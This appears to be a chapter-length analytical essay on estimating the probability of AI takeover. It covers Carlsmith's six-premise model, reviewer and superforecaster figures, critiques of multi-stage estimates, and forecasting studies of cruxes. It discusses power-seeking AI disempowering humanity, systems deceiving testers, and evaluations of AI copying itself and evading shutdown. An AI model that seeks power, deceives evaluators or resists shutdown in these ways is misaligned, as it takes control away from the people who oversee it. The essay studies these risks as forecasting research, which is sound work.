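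Climate scientists also had time to correct their scenarios. They can compare a scenario with measured emissions every year, yet 15 years passed after the publication of RCP8.5 before its successor's developers called emissions that high implausible. Christiano's estimate of about even odds of an AI takeover covers three years, which leaves little time for such a correction. Unlike the climate modelers, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put a probability on every premise in his argument.

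## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate of risk from power-seeking AI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided one route to catastrophe into six premises and assigned a probability to each. In this scenario, people build AI systems with goals their designers didn't intend, the systems seek power because it helps with almost any goal, and humanity permanently loses control. He multiplied the six probabilities to estimate a roughly 5% chance that this happens by 2070. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy also published reviews by twelve people who considered the same premises, so readers can compare their estimates with his at each step.

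### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and it has a reasonably accurate idea of what it would gain from power over people. Each probability below is conditional on all the premises above it.

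| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
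| 4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Disempowerment: this power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe: the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based the first figure on his own forecast of AI progress, which he didn't defend in the report, and he encouraged readers to substitute theirs. Most of his 20% doubt about incentives came from the possibility that collections of specialized programs will do the work without any system that makes its own plans.

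Carlsmith thought a perfectly aligned system would be very hard to build, especially with training methods that reward observed behavior without controlling the objectives behind it. But the third premise concerns only the situations a system actually encounters, and developers can restrict its abilities and surroundings as well as shape its goals. He also expected testing to catch many problems, unless systems deliberately hid them. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and he expected smaller accidents to come first as warnings, though he doubted that every developer would heed them. Even after damage on that scale, he thought people might well regain control.

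The sixth premise is mostly about values. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, Carlsmith treats an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures human civilization could realistically reach. Someone who expects AI systems to build a good future without human control would give this premise a lower probability.

Carlsmith's product counts only scenarios in which all six premises are true, which he acknowledged makes it a lower bound. For example, developers might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity when nobody has a strong incentive to. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also called the estimate unstable. Low and high values for the premises produced totals from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

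### Changing one premise

A reader who disagrees with one figure can replace it and keep the rest. With alignment difficulty at 80% instead of 40%, the total is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 10.3%

Carlsmith's total is the product of six probabilities, so the lowest ones leave the most room to raise it, and setting any of them to zero would make it zero. Setting the probability for either alignment difficulty or disempowerment to 100% would raise the total to 12.8%, whereas doing the same for the arrival of APS systems by 2070 would raise it only to 7.9%.

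The substitution is valid only if the reason for changing one premise does not affect the others. A reader might put alignment difficulty at 80% because they expect AI systems to deceive their testers. Systems capable of such deception are also more likely to cause great damage and to escape correction afterwards. If the reader therefore sets premises 3, 4 and 5 at 80%, the overall estimate is 25%.

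### The early premises since 2021

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%, but the note gave no reasons. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates, who posts online as Froolow, reports finding no revised figures for the separate premises. Certainty about the first two premises would raise the original estimate only to 9.9%, and neither was certain in 2022, so Carlsmith had probably become more pessimistic about some of the later ones as well.

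As of December 2026, his original estimates of 65% for the first premise and 80% for the second look too low. AI companies compete to sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, which is strong evidence for the second premise. The first is harder to judge because it requires systems to beat the best humans at tasks that bring power. But AI systems produced the surge of new mathematics in October 2026, and mathematics is a large part of scientific research.

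A reader who accepts the first two premises as true can multiply Carlsmith's other four figures to get 9.9%. But those figures average over every arrival date up to 2070, and he noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment. If APS systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers will have had only a small part of that time.

Kokotajlo raised this problem in an exchange with Carlsmith. He argued that if APS systems arrive by 2035, the risk should be at least 50%, because takeoff would probably be fast, there would be few or no warning accidents, and institutions would be as incompetent as they had been over Covid. Carlsmith disagreed because he thought alignment might turn out easier than Kokotajlo supposed, expected warnings whether the systems arrived early or late, and doubted that an early arrival implied a fast takeoff. Carlsmith's estimate would be more useful now if it gave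 separate figures for early and late arrival.

### Where the reviewers part

Ten of the twelve reviewers gave enough figures to compare with Carlsmith's. The last column multiplies only the probabilities for premises 3 to 6, which gives the estimated risk assuming the first two premises are true.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall estimate | Premises 3–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
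| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% | 63% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 51% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | 23% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 28% |
| Joe Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 9.9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 8% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 2% | 21% |
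| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | 5% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00015% |

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute merged some of the premises and put the risk at more than 77%. An anonymous computer scientist skipped one premise and put it below 0.001%.

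The reviewers agree most on the last premise, where every answer in the table lies between 50% and 98%. On incentives, everyone except Thorstad gave between 50% and 90%. Answers on alignment difficulty range from 0.1% to 80%, and on disempowerment from 0.5% to 95%. Most of the disagreement would remain even if every reviewer accepted the first two premises.

Like the invented forecasters Vera and Lena, Wallace and the anonymous engineer reached the same total, about 2%, for different reasons. Wallace thought APS systems unlikely by 2070 but very dangerous if people find them hard to align. The engineer thought such systems almost certain and alignment hard, but expected warnings and corrections to prevent great damage. If APS systems arrive, Wallace's figures imply a risk of 17% and the engineer's imply 2.5%.

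Thorstad's figures for alignment difficulty and disempowerment alone make his total 32,000 times lower than it would be with Carlsmith's. He wanted a stronger positive case for instrumental convergence, the reason Carlsmith expects AI systems to seek power. His later paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, sets out five challenges to mathematical results that other researchers cite in support of the idea. Such challenges are a good reason to be less confident that alignment is hard, but putting the probability as low as 0.1% would take strong evidence that it isn't hard.

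### The superforecasters' answers

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, generalists with verified records of accuracy on short-range questions. Open Philanthropy paid for the project. The forecasters first worked alone, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform, and updated their answers a final time in May. Carlsmith published the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

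| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Direct answer | None | 1% |

The superforecasters thought it twice as likely as Carlsmith did that people will face tempting but misaligned systems: the first three premises multiply to 42% on their figures and 21% on his. But they thought it about fifty times less likely that this would end in catastrophe, with the last three premises multiplying to 0.5% on their figures and 25% on his. A reader who saw only their total could wrongly conclude that they found the whole argument less plausible.

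The forecasters' direct estimate was five times the product of their probabilities for the premises, even though both were meant to describe the same event. Some of the gap may come from multiplying medians. The median for each premise can come from a different person, so the product of the medians doesn't generally equal the median of everyone's individual products. Some may also come from a bias in step-by-step estimates, which Good Judgment asked about directly in its survey.

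The same group also estimated a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%. The longer period and the different technology may explain why this figure is higher, but someone quoting "the superforecasters' estimate" could choose 0.2%, 1% or 2.4%.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat. The written reviews hadn't persuaded him much, superforecasters have less of a track record on long-range questions, and he had already allowed for thoughtful people being less worried than he was. He was especially reluctant to defer on the sixth premise because he considered it largely a matter of ethics. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% on that premise with his 95% raises the product of their estimates to 0.5%, so most of the difference between his estimate and theirs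 comes from the fourth and fifth premises.

### Whether long chains push estimates down

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long objected to estimates of this form. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he used the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave Trump a 2% chance. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. According to the reference entry *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Silver's reasoning still implied at best a 50% chance of passing each of the last two, or 25% for both, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%. A candidate who survives four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster first thought, and Silver's figures for the later stages didn't allow for that.

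People also avoid probabilities close to 100%, so Yudkowsky warned that a forecaster can push the apparent probability of anything toward zero by adding stages. Six premises at 90% each multiply to 53%. To reach a total of 90%, a forecaster would need to be about 98% sure of each premise.

The danger of misjudging a conditional probability is greatest at the fifth premise. Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment should apply to a world where developers have already deployed misaligned systems and earlier warnings didn't prevent a trillion dollars of damage. Institutions in that world have already failed several times, so a forecaster who imagines today's institutions responding at their best will give too low a figure. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agreed that the risk is at least 5% but called that number "much too low". He expected the response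 to be so incompetent that humanity could fail even if alignment were not especially hard.

Carlsmith had discussed these biases in the report and tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. It also came to about 5%, though he didn't think this proved much because he was already used to thinking with the original six. He pointed out that a shorter argument can hide how many things must go wrong. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman defended the method after Yudkowsky attacked Kaufman's staged estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman argued that listing the stages makes a forecaster think through each one and guards against the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how much can go wrong. The multiplication is correct as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier premises.

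Comparing the product of people's premise probabilities with their direct estimates gives some evidence about the size of the bias. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about premises adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that someone invents artificial general intelligence. Their average answers multiplied to 18.7%, but their average direct estimate was 23.2%. For the 14 who described themselves as experts, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%. The superforecasters' direct estimates are all higher than their products, from a quarter higher to five times as high.

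That is the direction Yudkowsky would predict, but we can't tell from the comparison which number is more accurate. Direct answers may be too high, and some of them include routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out.

Soares preferred to list everything that must go right for humanity to survive instead. This can bias the estimate in the other direction. If survival takes six successes and each has an 80% chance, given the earlier ones, the chance of survival is only 26%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a similar problem with lists of separate routes to disaster, where small overestimates add up. A forecaster who estimates the risk both ways and gets very different totals at least knows that one set of figures needs revising.

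### The order of events

When Bates searched online forums for models of AI catastrophe with explicit probabilities, he found Carlsmith's and ten by Carlsmith's reviewers. The reviewers argued about the probabilities but largely accepted the sequence of premises, and none significantly changed its structure.

In a later essay, Bates compared Carlsmith's model to a single runner clearing hurdles, with catastrophe at the finish line, and added two competitors. One stood for unrelated disasters, such as a pandemic or a permanent totalitarian government, and the other for a solution to alignment. The first to finish determines the outcome, because solving alignment prevents a later AI catastrophe and an unrelated disaster preempts one if it happens first.

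The dates came from a survey Bates ran in 2022. Respondents' median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. If the model uses only the medians, alignment is always solved a few years after the catastrophe. Bates instead drew dates at random from the individual answers and ran the model thousands of times, so alignment was sometimes solved first. The risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. Total catastrophic risk fell by less because other disasters became more likely.

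The size of the effect depends on treating alignment as a single discovery that removes all the risk, a simplification Bates admitted. Taking a third off Carlsmith's 5% would also partly count the same progress twice, because his figure for alignment difficulty already allows for decades of research. Bates's result still shows that a reader who replaces any of the six numbers continues to accept Carlsmith's view of how events unfold.

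### Low-risk and high-risk worlds

Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* keeps Carlsmith's sequence of premises and examines the uncertainty in their probabilities. Bates picked one survey respondent's answer at random for each premise, multiplied the answers to get a risk estimate, and repeated this 5,000 times. More than half of the estimates were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. Because no answer can exceed 100%, a single very low answer keeps the whole product small. Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, and that an average hides the split between safe worlds and very dangerous ones.

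His headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low estimates more influence than an ordinary average does. In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the forum version of the essay, an employee of the FTX Foundation objected that the ordinary average, 9.65%, is the right figure for betting. The law of total probability supports the objection. If a gamble is equally likely to have a 1% or a 49% chance of winning, the overall chance is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Bates replied that the whole distribution matters more than either average.

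He is right that it can matter for planning. A government that knew the risk was 50% might give up much of the economic benefit of advanced AI to reduce it, but would be very unlikely to do so if the risk were 1%. Research into which kind of world we live in could therefore be very valuable.

However, Bates's simulation is weak evidence about how common each kind of world is. It mixes answers from different people, so one total might combine an optimist's view of alignment with a pessimist's view of disempowerment. Carlsmith's reviewers who gave high figures for one of these premises tended to give high figures for the other. Bates acknowledged that his method is "incredibly brittle" when premises are correlated. Keeping each person's answers together would produce more extreme totals and a higher average.

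### A public estimate from 2025

In 2025 the blogger Liam Robins published a similarly structured estimate after a debate with Liron Shapira, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at roughly 50%. Shapira had listed eleven claims that contradict the case for doom, and Robins gave most of them a probability. For example, he put the chance that artificial general intelligence won't arrive by 2040 at 15%, and the chance that aligning superintelligence is tractable at 20%. He combined his probabilities to get a 30.63% risk of doom by 2040.

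He then multiplied this figure by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters think the risk is low, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments behave as if they expect to manage it. The result was 2.76%, within the 1–5% range he had believed before he started. Together, the three adjustments cut the estimate by a factor of eleven, so they affected the final number more than any of his answers about AI did.

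The calculation also mistakenly multiplies the probability by the adjustments, which Robins called Bayes factors. Bayes factors multiply odds. A 30.63% probability corresponds to odds of about 0.44 to 1, and applying the three factors to those odds gives a probability of 3.8%. Because Robins published every step, readers can correct the error without redoing his analysis. Readers who don't want to defer to superforecasters can also remove that factor, which raises the corrected estimate to about 17%.

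## Two studies that looked for the questions behind disagreement on AI risk

Carlsmith chose the premises of his argument himself, while the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make and use forecasts, had people who disagree about AI risk look for the premises. In two projects in 2022 and 2023, it asked forecasters and AI specialists which future events would change their estimates, how likely those events were, and what they would believe afterwards. A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's estimate. If two sides share a strong crux that resolves soon, they can wait for the answer and expect to end up closer together. Neither project found an event before 2030 that would close more than a small part of the gap.

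### Eight weeks of structured argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The collaboration took place in April and May 2023 with 22 participants, whom the team chose because they disagreed. The concerned group consisted of 11 AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The skeptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament.

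Every participant estimated the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction, or a collapse in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than Carlsmith's because it excludes a world in which billions of people live on under the control of AI systems.

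The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among skeptics. The debate accounted for little of this slight convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to AI risk that spring, just after GPT-4 came out.

The strict definition explains some of the gap between the groups. When the team asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the groups' medians were 32% and 1%. The gap is still large, so the groups disagree about more than whether a few people would survive.

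### Whether the two sides understood each other

Critics of the earlier tournament had suspected that superforecasters were unworried because they had barely considered the arguments. In the new project, the skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the work, and the concerned participants spent 31. The skeptics read a series of essays on why AI could make this the most important century in history, and most attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarize each other's views.

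At the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists largely matched. For instance, both groups gave the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of real-world evidence as reasons to expect low risk. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this moderate evidence that misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's list left out the argument at the top of the group's own list, that humanity survives only if many things go right. Soares used the same argument against Carlsmith's estimate, so the skeptics may have overlooked a central part of their opponents' case.

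### Events that would change minds

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the team turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of these, and about an hour on each of four questions. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The team then used the law of total probability to calculate each participant's implied probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

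The table gives the median answers to six questions with a deadline of 2030. Because they are medians, the figures in a row don't always fit together arithmetically.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
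| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

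Some of the most discussed questions were useless as cruxes. Neither faster economic growth nor a law requiring companies to test AI systems before release would change the median person's view of AI risk in either group.

Each group would learn the most if people it already trusts changed their minds. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median skeptic's wouldn't change. Participants seem to have assumed that people who reason well would change their minds only for a good reason, so they probably weren't just agreeing to go along with others.

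### Why the best crux closes only 5% of the gap

The question most likely to bring the groups together (first row of the table) was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organization would conclude that the best models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. The team compared each skeptic with each concerned participant, and some version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs.

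Rosenberg and colleagues work through one typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators find these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, so the gap would widen to about 30.3 points. If they don't, Yael would go down to 19.4%, Blake would hardly move, and the gap would narrow to about 19.2. Yael gave the event a 31.5% chance and Blake gave it 15%. The team settled on a figure in between, 22.2%, which makes the expected gap

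0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The answer would therefore close about one point of the 22.7-point gap. The team's headline figure of 5.35% comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement and is slightly higher.

Much of this follows from logic, because a person with consistent beliefs cannot expect new evidence to push them in a particular direction. If they did, they would already have moved. By Yael's own probabilities, her estimate after hearing the answer averages 22.9%, the same as before. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks the event is less likely than she does. The gap will average 20.9 points if his 15% is right and stay at 22.7 if her 31.5% is right. The two would converge mostly because Yael would grow less worried as the years passed without a warning.

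The skeptics' low initial estimates also limit the chance they can give to evidence that would raise those estimates sharply. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise it to 1%. The median skeptic would multiply their estimate by ten if evaluators found these abilities, but thought there was only a 1% chance of that.

Rosenberg and colleagues add that better questions may exist, and that surprises could happen in the seven decades between 2030 and 2100. They also measured one event at a time, so we can't infer from the 5% how people would respond to several alarming events in a row.

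Participants sometimes disagreed about whether an event would be good or bad news. One longer-range question was whether global economic growth would exceed 15% in any year before 2070. Ten people thought this would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. Such growth could mean that dangerously powerful AI exists, or that people have learned to control it. Policy questions were similarly ambiguous. A new AI law might reduce the risk, but its passage might also signal that AI had become frightening enough for politicians to act. The team believes most participants considered everything the event would reveal, so their answers don't show whether they thought a law would help.

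### Closer forecasts over a thousand years

In a survey on long-term outcomes, the median probability of at least one severe outcome from AI in the next thousand years was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the skeptics. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The groups disagreed much more about when such an outcome might happen.

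| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

(The medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.)

Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Skeptics attributed the delay to the many tasks that would still need people, slow progress in robotics, and the possibility that societies would choose not to use the technology widely.

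Rosenberg and colleagues see substantial evidence here that different long-term expectations drive the disagreement. But their comparison changes both the outcomes counted and the time period. Counting outcomes less severe than extinction and collapse raises the skeptics' estimate for the years before 2100 from 0.12% to 7.6%, and extending the period then brings it near the concerned group's. No one alive today can check a thousand-year forecast. The timing also matters for policy, because a 35% risk within a lifetime is more urgent than a 30% risk spread over a millennium.

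Some skeptics were nevertheless alarmed by their own figures. One argued that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

### Disagreements that go beyond AI

The team also looked for broader differences in how the groups think. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants more often started from the fate of large mammals, many of which died out after a more intelligent species arrived. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will kill everyone or that humanity will survive alongside something smarter than itself.

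Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned this explanation. One objected that preferring theory when thinking about AI isn't a worldview unless the same people reason that way about other things. Another suggested that the concerned group needs theory because it is predicting a break with the past, while skeptics can point to the historical record. Someone replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong no matter who makes them, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records counts against an argument. The study can't settle this, because its participants debated only AI. The best evidence for a deeper difference is that each group would learn little if the other changed its mind.

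### How to build a conditional tree

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find better questions by interviewing people one at a time. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the project drew on hour-long interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk.

A conditional tree starts with a person's current estimate for some distant outcome, in this study the chance that AI causes human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people remaining) by 2100. The interviewer usually asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would greatly raise the estimate. The interviewee picked the best one, made it more specific, and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. They then imagined themselves in that world and did the same for a later date, such as 2050, and again for 2070. In the finished tree, each event has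 a "yes" branch and a "no" branch, and every path ends in a revised estimate. An event in a tree must be informative but, unlike one of Carlsmith's premises, need not be necessary for the catastrophe.

Staff turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters, all skeptics from the adversarial collaboration, spent about a minute on each question. They later spent about 20 minutes each on a shortlist of 13, and on ten popular questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

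Seven of the superforecasters also considered every combination of answers to four of the best questions, which the adversarial collaboration had not done. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction was 0.94%. It would fall to about a third of that if none of the four alarming events happened, and rise to 10.7 times that, or roughly 10%, if all four did. Even the higher figure is below the average of about 17% at which the experts in the same study started.

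### The value-of-information formula

To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated each one's value of information (VOI), which measures how far a person expects learning the answer to move their estimate. If U is the catastrophe and C is the event in question, then

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

D measures how far a new probability p is from an old probability q:

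D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the answer changes nothing. It gives weight to proportional changes, so going from 0.1% to 0.2% counts far more than going from 15% to 15.1%.

The most informative question imaginable would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Its value is

Maximum = −P(U) log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) log(1 − P(U))

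Dividing a question's VOI by this maximum gives a percentage, which makes it possible to compare people whose starting estimates are very different.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an invented forecaster, Alice. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if it does, she would raise her estimate to 28%. Her estimate if it doesn't must then be

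(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 ≈ 15.7%

With logarithms to base 10, D is 0.00797 for the move from 20% to 28% and 0.00267 for the move from 20% to 15.7%. So

VOI = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 ≈ 0.0045

Alice's maximum is 0.217, so the question captures about 2.1% of it, which is about as good as the highest-ranked cruxes for the concerned group. A question can therefore shift someone's estimate by eight percentage points and still leave nearly all of their uncertainty unresolved.

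### What the raters found informative

The superforecasters' top question, at 6.34% of the maximum, described AI killing more than a million people by 2050 without anyone intending it, followed by a global response that experts consider ineffective. The team's one-minute screening had originally eliminated this question. The second-ranked question, at 3.55%, described AI systems preventing large numbers of people from voting, traveling or using their money by 2030.

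Both scores are averages raised by a single strong opinion. For the 2030 scenario, one person gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The question scored 25% of the maximum for that person and an average of about 0.5% for the other seven.

Interview questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular platform questions for the same period (p = .025). For questions resolving later, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). Removing the one extreme answer would cut the ninefold advantage to roughly sixfold. The selection process also favored the interview questions, because the superforecasters had helped to select most of the shortlist, while the team chose the platform questions for their popularity, and platforms don't aim to maximize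 VOI. The average interview question for 2030 still captured only about 1.2% of the maximum.

Eleven experts rated random selections of the questions, so each question received between four and six expert answers.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people, response ineffective (2050) | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, travel or banking (2030) | 3.55% | 1.26% |
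| Developers shut down a costly AI that has sought power (2050) | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts consider cheap, extinction-level pathogens feasible soon (2030) | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| High AI spending, alignment very difficult, little political attention (2070) | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned artificial general intelligence exists (2070) | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI matches human intelligence (2040, platform question) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

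Superforecasters found questions about visible harm the most informative. Experts also valued some of these questions, but they learned more from questions about whether AI had become generally capable and whether researchers had managed to align it. Experts also found questions for 2050–2070 much more informative than those for 2030 (5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.63%). This supports the suggestion that near-term cruxes are weak partly because 2030 is too early.

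The adversarial collaboration found a similar division between harm and alignment, but it isn't independent confirmation because the same superforecasters took part in both studies. No difference between individual questions in *Conditional Trees* was statistically significant. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that nobody knows how accurate people are at conditional forecasts. Their raters often began with contradictory answers, such as giving catastrophe together with some event a higher probability than catastrophe alone.

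### What has happened since

Most of the cruxes have until the end of 2030 to occur, so it is too early to count any of those as a "no". At least one has almost certainly occurred, because AI systems solved many novel mathematical problems in the surge of October 2026. In 2023, the median participants in the two groups had given this a 10% and a 20% chance of happening by 2030. They also expected it to barely change their views on risk. The median concerned participant expected to be slightly less worried, and the median skeptic expected to raise their risk estimate from 0.10% to 0.12%.

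The question about alignment researchers is still open. Christiano is one of the five people it names, and his coin-flip remark in Toronto suggests that his estimate has risen since 2023. However, he was talking about takeover at full speed, while the question is about existential catastrophe by 2100. If fewer than three of the five halve their estimates by 2030, the concerned group expects to become more worried and the skeptics expect no change, which would widen the gap between them.

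Checking whether people update as they predict is harder. McCaslin and colleagues suggested surveying the participants again once the 2030 questions resolve. Two of their superforecasters raised their estimates about fourfold between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was because of news about AI or because the superforecasters had thought through scenarios. A fourfold rise is larger than superforecasters predicted for most of the events on the shortlist.

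### The METR pilot

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute applied the same idea to the results of AI evaluations. They asked eight experts on forecasting AI and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress in effective compute, which expresses better algorithms and larger training runs as a single increase in computing power.

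The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended research projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, so this one condition removed most of the gap. Like Vera and Tom, the two groups differed mainly over how likely the condition was.

The two groups stopped agreeing at the next step, when METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' medians were above 18% for all four, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they supposed that AI progress had sped up threefold or even tenfold, but the gap didn't close. They disagreed about the conditional estimates themselves, as Vera and Lena did, and as Carlsmith and the superforecasters did over his later premises.

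These medians are fragile, because the sample was tiny and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR acknowledges that its experts don't represent the field. But the written explanations help explain the remaining gap, because they show that the two groups imagined different worlds under the same condition. The experts generally took a tripling in speed to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided about that.

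### People who think in different terms

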